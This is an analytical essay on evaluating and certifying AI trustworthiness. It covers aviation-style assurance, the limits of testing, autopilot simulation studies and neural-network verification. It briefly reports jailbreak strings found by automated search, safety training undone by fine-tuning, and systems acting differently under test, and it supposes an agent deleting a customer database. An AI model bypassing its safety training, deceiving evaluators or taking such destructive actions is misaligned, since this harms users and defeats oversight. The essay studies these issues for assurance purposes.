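# Can the trustworthiness of AI systems be evaluated at design time, and when should external certification stand in?

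## What it means to evaluate trustworthiness at design time

Design-time evaluation assesses a system before it is used, based on how its makers specified, built and, if it learns, trained it. Makers of aircraft and other systems whose failure can kill have long relied on it. They write down what the system must do, show by proof or analysis that the design does it, test the product, and submit the resulting file to an authority that decides whether the system may operate. Systems that learn their behaviour from data, especially neural networks, fit this process badly because much of the file does not exist for them. Researchers disagree about how much of the missing material better methods could supply, and whether certification by an outside body that has examined the finished system could make up for the rest.

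### The terms, applied to an emergency brake

A car's emergency braking system uses sensors to measure the road ahead and software to compute whether a collision is near, then applies the brakes without the driver. The system is trustworthy to the degree that people can justifiably rely on it to behave as required despite faults, misuse and unexpected events, a definition that closely follows Sifakis (2018). *System Design in the Era of IoT*, his essay, lists what such a system has to withstand: errors in its design and code, hardware failures, users who make mistakes or attack it, and disturbances from the physical world. For the brake, these might be a wrong sign in a formula, a dead radar, a driver who puts a sticker over the sensor, and low sun on a wet road. Trustworthiness is different from trust, which is the driver's attitude and can be high even when the brake is bad.

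Putzer and Wozniak (2020), in *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, observe that trustworthiness has no generally accepted definition. They let each project choose which properties the term covers, from a list that includes safety, security, privacy, usability and legal compliance. These properties can conflict, as security and usability often do. Evaluators therefore have to specify which properties they mean before they can judge whether a brake is trustworthy.

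In Sifakis's strict sense, verification provides conclusive evidence that a system has a stated property by exhaustively and rigorously checking a model of the system. Testing runs the system on chosen or sampled inputs and judges the results. For example, a thousand runs at a foam dummy on a track are testing, while a proof that no speed within the stated limits leads to contact is verification. Some engineers use the word more loosely. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) calls verification the process that establishes justified confidence in safe and correct operation, which would include a good test campaign. The strict sense is more useful for this question because much of the disagreement is about what testing can do when exhaustive checks are unavailable.

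Verification and validation both measure a system against requirements, so Chance (2023) insists in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* that a clear specification has to come first. Validation checks whether the requirements were the right ones. If a specification requires a brake to stop hard for every drifting plastic bag, a brake that does so passes verification but fails validation. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) add in *Autonomics* that validation is hard even in principle, because what users wanted may stay unstated until they see a prototype that does something else.

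Evaluation is the general term for all such assessment. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's systems, records and claims against a standard. Someone who audits the brake's manufacturer may read test logs without ever driving the car. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a system, process or organisation meets stated requirements, within a stated scope and period. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes certification as a legal rather than a scientific assessment. A certificate records a decision by someone entitled to make it, and how much we can learn about the brake from it depends on the evidence the certifier had.

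### How a conventional system wins approval

Aviation has the most demanding version of the process. Sifakis gives the reliability that standards expect of an aircraft as about 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, against roughly 10⁻⁶ for a rocket and perhaps 10⁻⁴ for best-effort systems. One failure in a billion hours is one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight, which is too long to test, so most of the confidence has to come from the design. DO-178B, which governed airborne software for two decades, and its successor DO-178C organise the work that produces this confidence. The car's brake can illustrate the steps if it is treated as a piece of avionics.

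The work begins with requirements, which engineers break down from the whole system to its parts. Harel and colleagues offer one that suits the example: the brakes must come on when the car senses a stationary obstacle and the stopping distance at the current speed is less than one second. (A distance is not a time, but an engineer could tighten the sentence in a minute, and that is rather the point of having it in writing.)

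Next comes a model of the controller and its surroundings. Suppose the car moves at speed v, the brakes take r seconds to bite, and the tyres then deliver a deceleration of at least a. The car covers vr before it begins to slow and v²/2a while it slows. A controller that brakes no later than the moment when the gap has shrunk to

vr + v²/2a + m

therefore halts the car at least m metres short of the obstacle. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with r = 0.2 seconds, a = 8 m/s² and m = 1 metre, the threshold is 4 + 25 + 1 = 30 metres.

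These few lines are a small proof that holds for every speed, which no number of track runs could establish. But the proof holds only while the model is accurate. On a wet road that allows half the deceleration, the same controller hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second. Analysts justify the delay r separately, by computing an upper bound on how long the software can take on its particular processor. Sifakis warns that on sophisticated hardware such bounds can become too loose to be useful, and mentions that the flight-control software of most Airbus types runs on bare metal, with no operating system, which keeps the analysis manageable.

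So far the proof assumes that everything works. *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018), a companion essay, describes how engineers then list the harmful events that could break this assumption. For each event, they design a mechanism that detects the fault, isolates it and recovers from it, usually through redundancy. With these mechanisms, such as a second radar for the brake, no single failure is immediately fatal.

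The engineers then test the product, using a coverage criterion to decide when the tests have exercised enough of it. The criterion might require the tests to run every line of code, or every branch. For the most critical airborne software, DO-178B also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The brake's decision has two conditions, "obstacle sensed" and "gap below threshold". Three tests are enough to meet the requirement for this decision, one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. A reviewer can use the same criterion to check that the tester did not stop early.

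An authority outside the company reviews all this. Regulators rely on standards, in which panels of experts set out how a maker can show compliance. Sifakis notes that a correct proof is not enough. The maker has to convince an institution, so the procedure behind the proof must also be open to checking. The design is frozen after approval. Aircraft makers even buy and store enough microprocessors for an estimated 50 years of production, because a new chip would make the product different from the one the authority examined.

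DO-178B is a high standard to compare AI against, but by Sifakis's own account it cannot guarantee the absence of bugs. It lets an authority check the quality of the development process and gives model-based guarantees against predicted mishaps. The method is expensive and suits systems of some hundreds of thousands of lines of code. It also tends to assume that engineers know all the requirements at the outset, which Sifakis says anyone with minimal design experience knows to be unrealistic.

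### What a trained network lacks at each step

Suppose a neural network replaces the hand-written controller. It takes camera images as input, outputs a braking command, and was trained on recordings that people had labelled with the right response.

The first problem with a learned component is specifying what it should do. Harel and colleagues note that engineers can turn a written braking rule into a working component in more than one way, but that for a component that learned to avoid collisions from examples, it is unclear how to specify the task, either before building it or when testing it. Engineers can still require that the whole car not hit pedestrians. But no formula picks out "pedestrian" among the possible arrays of pixels, and if engineers had one, they would hardly need the network.

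Engineers also lack a model of the network in their own terms, such as gaps, speeds and obstacles. This loss is less obvious because a network is, in one sense, its own perfect model, made of fully explicit arithmetic. Unlike a conventional design, an end-to-end network generally doesn't divide into parts with known functions. Sifakis concludes that engineers have to treat learned components as black boxes.

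Proof is sometimes possible. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes how Katz and colleagues verified exact safety properties of a network for ACAS Xu, an airborne collision avoidance system, using a solver that searches for any input that would break the property. They could write the properties down because the network's inputs were a few numbers, such as the distance and bearing of the other aircraft. There is no comparable property to write down when the input is a camera image of a child. Verification is also NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known method explodes as the network grows. *Bounding the Black Box* puts the practical ceiling at a few thousand neurons.

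The old criteria for testing software become trivial when applied to neural networks. A single image passed through an ordinary feed-forward network executes every line of its code, so line coverage reaches 100 per cent after one test and the tester has learned almost nothing. Developers of self-driving cars often cite miles driven instead, which Harel and colleagues consider insufficient. They want at least some measure of how many states of the car and its surroundings the tests have reached, though they doubt that the fraction of states reached would be enough on its own.

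The authority has little evidence to assess and few standards to assess it against. Putzer and Wozniak noted in 2020 that ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, did not define how to apply AI safely. A separate ISO specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, followed only in 2024. They also cite a more hopeful review by Rick Salay, which found most of the 34 methods that ISO 26262 lists for developing software units applicable to machine learning, with seven needing adaptation. But their example is the initialisation of variables, and a network with every variable properly initialised can still fail to brake for a child. Methods of that kind catch mistakes in the program that runs the network, while the behaviour in dispute comes from the network's weights. In aviation, the standards body EUROCAE and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency have set up a working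 group to find a way to certify neural networks.

### When, who and how much

"Design-time" describes when an evaluation happens and "external" describes who does it, so design-time evaluation and external certification are not mutually exclusive, though people often treat them that way. An evaluation can happen during design, on the finished product before release, or in operation. The developer or an outsider can do it, and it can cover all uses or only named scenarios. These options can be combined freely. For example, a manufacturer can prove its own brake correct at design time for a single scenario, a stationary car ahead on a dry road. A public laboratory can test the finished car by driving it at dummies before anyone may sell it. An insurer can collect logs from every brake on the road, in all weather, for years.

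Who evaluates a system, when they do it and what scope the evaluation covers are separate questions, and arguments go wrong when they treat an answer to one as an answer to another. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) calls for a clear separation between those who build systems and those who evaluate them, and also for evaluating deployed systems rather than models alone. Both demands may be right, but neither implies the other, since an independent laboratory could examine only training records and a developer could monitor its own deployed product. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) changes only the timing. It would replace "design, verify, and deploy" with a provisional verification whose assumptions engineers keep re-validating after release, which leaves open who should do it. Sifakis's complaint that a toaster needs an independent laboratory's certificate while carmakers certify their own autonomous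 vehicles is only about who evaluates. It fits American rules better than European ones, under which an authority must approve a type of car before sale. The car industry's own scale of automation includes scope: a Level 4 vehicle drives itself only in limited areas or special circumstances, while a Level 5 vehicle has no such limit.

Certification mainly determines who judges the system. In the aviation process it comes last and relies on all the earlier work. The authority adds independence and legal force, but it adds new facts about the software only through checks it runs itself. Replacing design evidence with certification makes little sense for the hand-written brake, because the design evidence is what the authority certifies. It becomes a real question for the trained brake, whose file contains training records and test scores instead of a requirement, a model and a proof. The certifier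 then has to decide whether trials of the finished product, perhaps in a few named scenarios, can substitute for the missing evidence.

### How the question arose

Doubt about design-time assurance predates today's language models and did not arise from neural networks alone. In 2018 Sifakis described systems engineering as at a turning point, moving from correctness established at design time to correctness that a system maintains by adapting as it runs. He argued that engineers of autonomous systems in open surroundings have to stop trying to guarantee trustworthiness in advance, because nobody can foresee every hazard a car will meet. He thought they should still establish predictable critical properties at design time and leave the uncertain ones to controllers that detect a bad state in time to recover from it. He was uneasy that Tesla was changing its cars' software about once a month,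 which breaks the rule that a certified product stays unchanged, and he feared that authorities would accept self-certified vehicles without conclusive evidence. The same essay calls for new standards for third-party certification.

Harel and colleagues, writing in PNAS in 2020, distinguished two causes of the difficulty. One is the learned component, with the gaps described above. The other is the unpredictability of the world in which the system works, which they argue would remain even if every open problem in machine learning were solved or engineers used no learning at all. For example, a valet-parking robot may need to detect a child left in the car or a pet asleep underneath it, and even a perfectly readable program can fail to do so if nobody anticipated the situation. A method that makes the network easier to interpret therefore helps only with the first cause, while restricting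 the system to named scenarios helps mostly with the second. Harel and colleagues also concede that insurance and the courts might let such systems onto the market without any technical breakthrough.

Putzer and Wozniak drew a more conservative conclusion from the same difficulties. They maintain that trustworthiness has to enter a product during design, so they extend the existing safety standards with extra phases for AI components and open environments. In 2023, Chance reported that some commentators held the opposite view. They considered the proof required for design-time verification intractable for complex, highly automated systems, and concluded that some form of run-time checking has to take over. The most recent and least compromising statement is in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, where Sifakis (2026) holds that tests can refute claims about a neural network's behaviour but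 no available method can verify them.

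## The case that full assessment is out of reach

Sifakis published the fullest version of the pessimistic case in 2026. He thinks safety-critical tasks call for failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, and he predicts that nobody will be able to give learned systems the level of assurance that mathematical models give traditional ones. His argument is mainly about evidence, so it would apply even to a learned system that met this rate, because its makers could not show that it did.

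Sifakis divides the properties that make a system trustworthy into behavioural and cognitive ones. Behavioural properties depend only on a system's inputs and outputs, and include never entering a dangerous state, keeping out unauthorised users and responding fast enough to be useful. All the properties engineers have traditionally required of critical systems are behavioural. Cognitive properties depend on how a system reaches its decisions, and therefore on what it knows, which norms it holds and how it weighs costs. Honesty is cognitive because a person who says something false may be lying or mistaken, and the words are the same either way. Sifakis argues that testing is the only way to assess a neural network's behavioural properties, though a poor one, and that it is entirely unsuitable for assessing cognitive properties.

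### Refuting without verifying

No number of safe trips can prove that a car never hits anyone, because the car could always meet a situation that hasn't been tested. Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, allows an exception for systems that have no memory and a finite set of inputs, since a tester could in principle try every input. An image classifier is technically such a system, but even a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image with 256 possible shades per pixel can take 256⁷⁸⁴ forms. That number is nearly 1,900 digits long, far too many images to test.

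*Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) concludes that a sample of well-behaved answers from a language model can support a prediction about its future answers but cannot guarantee them. It draws on an argument that Symons and Horner made about ordinary software in 2019. A program with one yes-or-no branch has two possible paths, and each further independent branch doubles the number. Fifty branches give about 10¹⁵ paths, which would take some 36 years to test at a million a second. Doubling the number of machines allows for only one more branch in the same time. Symons and Horner call this the path-complexity catastrophe. Testers can run only a tiny fraction of the paths and have to infer how the rest behave. According to the argument, they can do so only by assuming how errors are distributed across the untested paths.

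The path count shows only that testing alone cannot provide a guarantee. The same count applies to airborne software, which authorities still approve, mostly on evidence about how its makers developed it, reviewed it and tested it against its requirements. Where engineers also have a proof, it can cover all paths at once, just as the stopping-distance formula for the emergency brake covered every speed. The path count would therefore put assurance out of reach only if learned systems lacked these other kinds of evidence. The argument also applies only loosely to neural networks, because every input to a feed-forward network takes the same path and the difficulty comes from the huge number of possible inputs.

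The worry about the spread of errors is overstated too. Testers who draw cases at random from the situations a system will meet can bound its failure rate without knowing where the failures lie, although very small rates require an impractically large sample. But they have to assume that future use will resemble the sample, and attackers will make sure it doesn't. Spelda and Stritecky cite Zou and colleagues, whose automated search found strings of text that made a range of models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. They also cite Qi and colleagues, who needed fewer than 100 training examples to undo a model's safety training, after which the earlier test results no longer described the model.

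Tests logically cannot establish a universal claim, and no future tool will change that. Logic does not rule out proofs, however. In 2023 Sifakis wrote that extracting a model of a network's behaviour is theoretically possible, since the function at each node is known. He attributed the failure to do this in practice to nonlinearity and the network's complexity. Katz and colleagues have proved properties of a small collision-avoidance network, which contradicts his 2026 statement that only testing can validate the properties of neural networks. It would be more defensible to say that nobody has such proofs for a network that drives by camera or holds a conversation.

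### Easy cases that a hard case does not cover

Testers who cannot try everything need a coverage criterion. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) say that two different sets of tests with the same coverage should produce about the same score. Miles driven is a poor criterion because a million miles on empty motorways counts the same as a million in city traffic. Sifakis explains that tests for a car would have to cover the variety of road layouts and, for each layout, the range of positions and speeds of everything moving on it. He knows of no criterion for deciding which combinations are enough.

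Raw counts of failures and successes can both mislead. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, mention a test generator, DoppelTest, that produced 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in accidents. Only four of the 52 were distinct. The others repeated them with changes to objects that did not affect how the car should drive. Their example of an uninformative success is a merge in which two cars approach the same point at the same constant speed. If the danger zone extends five metres either side of that point, the cars can collide only when their distances from it differ by ten metres or less. Otherwise, a car will pass the test even if it ignores the other one completely.

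Engineers usually compensate for the lack of coverage by testing the worst case. If a bridge holds forty tonnes, they infer that it will hold twenty. This inference assumes that a system which passes a test at one level of difficulty also passes at lower levels, a property Sifakis counts as part of rationality. He maintains, citing the 2024 study, that simulations have shown that AI driving agents lack this property.

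In that study Li and colleagues ran four open-source autopilots (Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL) in a simulator. The autopilots had to merge onto a main road, change lanes, and cross junctions with a yield sign and with traffic lights. In most of these tests the car has to decide whether to go or wait while another vehicle approaches with right of way and a third is on the road beyond. From each car's acceleration and braking, the researchers calculated the smallest distances to the two other vehicles at which going is safe in the worst case. They needed these limits because many test methods blame the car for failing in situations that no driver could survive. They then varied both distances from 0 to 320 metres, in steps of 40 at first and in smaller steps wherever the car switched from waiting to going. If an autopilot is rational, a safe "go" at one pair of distances implies a safe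 "go" whenever both distances are at least as large, and a few tests near the boundary are enough to cover the whole range.

The 14,506 test cases exposed 3,962 defects, a rate of 27.31 per cent. The rate was 16.66 per cent for merges, 21.48 per cent for lane changes, 34.78 per cent at traffic lights and 50.22 per cent at yield signs. Autoware had no defects in lane changes because it never changed lanes. The researchers deliberately concentrated on the boundary between waiting and going, and the total includes breaches of traffic rules and 667 software failures as well as collisions, so these are not failure rates on the road.

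Most of these defects have little to do with rationality. They occurred near the boundary, where worst-case testers would look anyway. Li and colleagues report irrational safety violations for only one autopilot in one situation, Apollo changing lanes at 15 metres per second. But their tables contain another case, in which Apollo is standing still, waiting to merge, and a car is coming from 90 metres away. When the next vehicle on the main road is 5 to 30 metres beyond the merging point, Apollo merges safely. When that vehicle is 35 to 85 metres beyond it, Apollo waits. At 90 metres or more, Apollo pulls out and hits the side of the approaching car. The researchers class these eight collisions as failures of the transition from waiting to going, although the collisions also fit the paper's definition of irrationality. Apollo crashed only when it had more room ahead, so a tester who tried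 only the tight merges would have passed it.

This study shows that some autopilots are irrational but not that AI is the reason, which makes it difficult to use as Sifakis does. The simulator gave each autopilot a finished description of the scene, including the positions and speeds of the other vehicles, so neural perception played no part. Li and colleagues say that such anomalies might come from the way neural networks operate or from "sloppy design".

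Li and colleagues' 2025 follow-up is better evidence. It added four end-to-end AI autopilots, in which a learned system does all the driving. All four produced irrational safety failures in one or two of the scenario types, at rates between 1.7 and 7.3 per cent of test cases. Among the four older, modular autopilots, only Apollo did, at 3.9 per cent in lane changes. If anything, the comparison understates the learned systems' failures, because two of them, MILE and Transfuser, never changed lanes and so could not fail irrationally in that scenario. A third, LMDrive, merged ahead of a car 35 metres away, but waited when the researchers added a second car ten metres behind the first. Waiting was safe, but the second car should have made no difference. All eight systems were open, and commercial autopilots may be more carefully built. Neither study tested human drivers in the same scenarios,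 so we don't know how often people fail the easy version of something they have managed in a harder one.

Coverage arguments also assume that if a system passes safely through some state, it would have been safe starting from there. The 2025 paper calls this property determinacy, and the braking distances that the 2024 study calculated from Apollo's own deceleration rules show how it can fail. From 20 metres per second, Apollo stops within 50 metres, and on the way it slows to 15 metres per second with 20.4 metres to go. But if Apollo starts braking at 15 metres per second, it needs 31.7 metres, so it cannot stop in the same 20.4 metres. This happens because Apollo's braking force depends on how long it has been braking, and a car that has just begun to brake slows less quickly than one that has been braking for longer.

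LGSVL's brakes do not have this flaw, which suggests that determinacy depends on design. Li and colleagues take the same view of rationality and recommend building autopilots to have both properties. They say that strong enough guarantees are impossible, but add "under the current state of the art". Until such autopilots exist, testers can drop the assumption of rationality and try the easy cases as well. That is practical with two distances to vary, as in these experiments, but ten variables with fifteen values each give about 577 billion combinations.

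### When no formula defines the right answer

A tester also has to know whether the system's response was correct. For a chess program, the tester can check this against the rules of the game. Sifakis calls a system technical if a formula can decide, for any input, whether the output is right. Language models are non-technical in this sense, because someone first has to interpret the words. Sifakis accepts that people can check an answer about the capital of France without ambiguity, but he holds that the results of evaluating fairness or freedom from bias have no objective value. He also finds it difficult to imagine a coverage criterion for questions in natural language, which leaves evaluators relying on benchmarks that experts devise and people mark.

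But whether an exact standard exists depends more on the task than on the kind of system. A language model that writes a program or a formal proof produces something a machine can check, and Spelda and Stritecky describe a training method that uses such checkers in place of a learned model of human preferences to improve mathematical ability. Conversely, Sifakis lists autopilots among the technical systems, although one that drives by camera has sensory input and so doesn't fit his definition. Testers can assess an autopilot because they look at what happens on the road. In the 2024 study, one check was whether two vehicles had been in the danger zone of a junction at the same time, which didn't require knowing how the autopilot had interpreted the scene. Evaluators can do much the same for a language system that acts on the world, for example by checking whether an agent deleted a customer's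 database.

For answers that need human judgement, "no objective value" is an overstatement. Evaluators can measure how often independent markers agree, and examination boards accept imperfect agreement every year. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing about what a fair answer would be, better tests will not resolve the dispute, because it is about the requirement. This limit is lasting, but it applies equally to human candidates.

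A mathematical result also seems to set a limit in principle. According to Spelda and Stritecky, Glukhov and colleagues showed that filtering a model's outputs by safety rules is formally undecidable, meaning that no program can get every case right. Such results rule out a universal method, but not success in particular cases. For example, no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever stop, yet engineers do prove that particular control routines stop on time. Spelda and Stritecky also cite evidence that trained filters make a model harder to subvert.

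### What a system knows

The part of the argument about cognitive properties is the most ambitious. Sifakis borrows the notation of epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge, and calls an agent x dishonest about a statement p if

says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p)

Under this definition, x is dishonest when it asserts p while knowing that p is false. Suppose a chatbot says that the Earth is flat. A transcript is enough to establish that it made the assertion, but whether it knew the assertion was false depends on what it has stored, and very different chatbots could have produced the same transcript. One might have stored the correct shape of the Earth and asserted the opposite. Another might have learned from bad sources, and a third might have nothing that amounts to a view and be continuing the text in a likely way. Only the first is dishonest. He defines irresponsible action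 similarly, as doing something while knowing that one's norms forbid it. By this definition, a car that runs a red light because it has never learned the rule is not acting irresponsibly, though the danger to a pedestrian may be the same.

The formula needs some repair before a certifier could use it. It counts a chatbot as dishonest for playing a flat-Earther in a comedy sketch at the user's request, though nobody is deceived. Sifakis says that a charge of lying also requires a norm against knowingly asserting falsehoods, but the formula omits this norm, and an agent that held it could still take part in the sketch. The formula also misses some deception. If a sales program wrongly believes a car's brakes are faulty and tells the buyer they are fine, the formula does not count it as dishonest. "Believes" would be better than "knows" in the formula, because people can only know what is true.

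A single answer does not reveal what a system knows, but a large number of answers may. If a chatbot teaches schoolchildren that the Earth is round, calculates long-haul flight paths correctly and tells only the members of a flat-Earth forum that it is flat, an observer has good grounds to conclude that it has the correct information and is misreporting it to the forum. Courts infer what defendants knew in roughly the same way. The inference can be wrong, particularly if a system behaves differently under test, but testers make other inductive inferences of the same general sort. Researchers can also examine a network's internal activations, whereas examiners have no such access to a human candidate. Sifakis calls access to a system's knowledge and reasoning extremely difficult, if not impossible, given the current state of the art, so this claim too is about present tools.

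He illustrates the need for cognitive properties with two examinations. In one, an AI system passes the driving test that people take, which he says would obviously not be enough to let it drive. Examiners accept a short test from a human candidate because they assume the candidate has a mental model of the world, understands the traffic rules, is aware of other drivers' intentions and can make ethical judgements in unforeseen circumstances. The AI system has shown only that its outputs can match a competent driver's under controlled conditions.

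This is the most persuasive passage in the argument, and it needs less philosophy than Sifakis gives it. Examiners assume that people who can manage a roundabout in sunshine can also manage one in drizzle, because long experience of human drivers supports it. The 2025 autopilot results are some evidence that the assumption fails for machine-learned drivers. One can accept this argument without deciding whether a machine understands anything, so Sifakis's appeal to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room adds little. In that thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Whatever this shows about understanding, a system that always answered as well as a competent person would be as reliable as that person.

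The other example is the final medical examination. Sifakis expects an AI system to do as well as human students, but denies that this would entitle it to practise, because it would lack empathy, judgement, accountability and the ability to explain and justify its decisions. But passing written papers doesn't entitle students to practise unsupervised either. The students go on to work under senior doctors, who watch how they use their judgement and explain themselves, so people already assess these abilities by observation.

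Sifakis says we trust people partly because they are liable for what they do and can be punished, and that it makes no sense to put a machine in jail. The same is true of an infusion pump, yet authorities approve infusion pumps because a manufacturer and a hospital are accountable for them. Accountability belongs to the arrangements around a machine, so no evaluation of the machine alone can establish it.

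He himself also narrows the role of cognitive properties. He says that when Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise a truck and the driver died, that was a failure of safety and had nothing to do with ethics, and he says the same of a chatbot that explains how to make a bomb. If these are behavioural failures, a certifier can test for them without assessing the system's cognitive properties. Those properties matter mainly for predicting cases that nobody has tested. A chatbot that refuses to help with a bomb because it applies a rule will probably refuse when the request is reworded, while one that refuses because the wording resembles its training examples may not. Spelda and Stritecky report a similar failure to generalise as one explanation of successful attacks, in which safety training did not extend to harmful abilities that earlier testing had missed.

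### Whether current systems can reason

Sifakis adds that systems based on machine learning have very limited reasoning capabilities and no conceptual model of the world. As a statement about performance, this does not fit the best models of 2026, which work through difficult problems in mathematics and programming. His criticism of their planning mostly concerns two prompting methods. Chain of thought makes a model write out its steps before answering, and tree of thoughts makes it explore several lines of reasoning and backtrack. He objects that both produce fixed sequences of actions without feedback from a changing environment. The objection is fair to those methods, but it does not apply to an agent that runs a program, reads the error message and changes its plan.

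However, Sifakis's argument needs only the weaker claim that these systems are too inconsistent for success on a hard problem to guarantee success on an easier one. High scores on hard problems do not refute this claim, because inferring from them that a model will also solve easier problems assumes that it is consistent. Researchers could test the claim directly by taking problems that a model has solved, making them easier or adding irrelevant details, and counting the new failures, much as the autopilot researchers moved the other cars further away. Sifakis cites only the driving simulations as evidence of this inconsistency. How far it extends to language models is an open empirical question, and the answer may change with each generation of models.

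### Withhold, or approve one scenario at a time

Sifakis argues that people should not deploy a system where trust is essential if nobody can verify that it has the cognitive properties that trust requires. He calls the argument that AI is "good enough" for certain applications a dangerous lure, and wants the difficulties to stimulate research rather than lead to lower standards. The scale of deployment strengthens his case. Li and colleagues point out that a dangerous combination of distances and speeds that is very unlikely for one car in simulation may still occur regularly across a very large number of cars on the road. A software flaw is also present in every car that runs the same software, unlike one driver's bad habit.

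The rule is weak because it leaves unclear what would satisfy it. If trust requires only that a system be honest and follow norms, as his formulas define these, then a system might one day qualify if engineers could read its knowledge, and the ban would be temporary. But he also argues that machines cannot be responsible as people are, because they cannot suffer a penalty. If trust requires that kind of responsibility, no machine will ever qualify, and the rule permanently excludes AI from medicine and perhaps from driving, however well it performs. He does not weigh the harm to patients and passengers who would have been safer with the machine.

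The same pessimism can also lead an authority to approve a system for one described scenario, rather than require someone to vouch for it in every context. In 2023 Sifakis supplied suitable wording for such an approval, which he calls the replacement test. A system S1 can replace a system S2 at a task, within a context C, if S1 succeeds on every input on which S2 succeeds. S2 may be a person. For a car, C is the operational design domain, the stated set of roads, speeds, weather and traffic rules for which its makers designed it. Fixing the context removes variables, and with few enough of them testers can try the easy cases as well as the hard ones.

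Limiting approval to a named scenario leaves the earlier difficulties in place, because the approval still makes a claim about every input within that scenario. Apollo's eight collisions all happened in one narrow scenario, a merge from standstill onto a road with a limit of 80 kilometres per hour. Approval for separate scenarios is also little evidence of safety over a whole journey unless the results can be combined. Li and colleagues name three conditions for a rigorous test method that would allow this: safety in the separate scenarios has to imply safety in any sequence of them, the autopilot has to behave reproducibly, and it has to be rational. To get reproducible results, they had to change how Autoware schedules its modules and switch off an option in Apollo that lets modules run in parallel. A certifier who made the same changes would be approving a slightly different product from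 the one on the road.

Keeping a system inside its approved scenario is also a problem, and a harder one for language models than for cars. An operator can confine a robotaxi to certain streets and recall it when it starts to snow. But users of a chatbot approved for tax questions can type anything, including one of the strings that Zou and colleagues found in their search.

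## The case that proof and architecture can deliver assurance

Researchers who are more hopeful than Sifakis about design-time assurance build on results like Katz and colleagues' proofs about a collision-avoidance network. Some try to prove more properties of larger networks. Some want proofs about what an AI system will do to the world around it. Others leave the network unproved and surround it with simpler parts that engineers can verify. Each approach provides real guarantees, and the dispute is mostly about how much they cover of the behaviour people care about.

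### Proving that small changes do no harm

The property that researchers most often try to prove about a network is local robustness. Suppose an image x has the correct label c, "child", and the network gives each label j a score s(x, j) and outputs the label with the highest score. The network is locally robust at x, within a radius ε, if

∀z: (|zₖ − xₖ| ≤ ε for every k) ⇒ (s(z, c) > s(z, j) for every j ≠ c)

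Here z is any altered image and k runs over its pixel values. If the property holds, changing each pixel value by at most ε cannot change the label. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and an ε of two brightness levels, a single proof covers up to 5³⁰⁷² images.

The simplest way to find such a proof is interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Take a toy network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, which brakes if its output y is above zero:

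h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), y = h₂ − h₁

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the neurons output 0.5 and 1.5, so y is 1 and the car brakes. If each input can vary by up to 0.1 in either direction, x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7. The output is then at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, which proves that the car brakes for every input in the range.

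With ε = 0.3 the same method fails. It puts h₁ between 0 and 1.1 and h₂ between 0.9 and 2.1, so its lower bound for y is −0.2, although y never falls below 0.4. The bound is too low because it combines the largest h₁, which needs x₁ = 1.3, with the smallest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.7. Splitting the range of x₁ at 1.0 gives a lower bound of 0.1 in each half, which completes the proof. With ε = 0.5 no method can succeed, because the inputs 1 and 0 give an output of zero and the car doesn't brake.

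Splitting also makes verification computationally intensive. An image has thousands of inputs, so verifiers often split on the neurons instead, considering separately the cases where a neuron's output is positive and where it is zero. Fixing the state of every neuron reduces the network to a linear formula, which is easy to check, but n undecided neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

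Nobody is likely to find a method that always avoids this explosion, because searching for a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that shows why. It turns 3-SAT, a classic logic puzzle, into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and solving it means setting each letter to true (1) or false (0) so that every clause is true. Anyone can check a solution quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

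The network can have one neuron for each clause. For "A or B or not C", the neuron ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only when every clause is true. The second output is the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x, which is zero only if each input is exactly 0 or 1. Inputs that make the first output at least 1 and the second at most zero therefore exist only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that always found such inputs quickly would also quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle and thousands of other problems for which no fast method has been found in decades.

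This result is about the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier. The benchmark has 100 puzzles with up to 100 letters each, and four of the competing verifiers solved them all.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The competition has run every year since 2020. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines splitting with bounds that are linear formulas in the inputs, which lose less information than intervals. On the toy network with ε = 0.3, such bounds can show that y is at least 0.35 without splitting. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the networks.

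| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Sentence classifiers for chatbots | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

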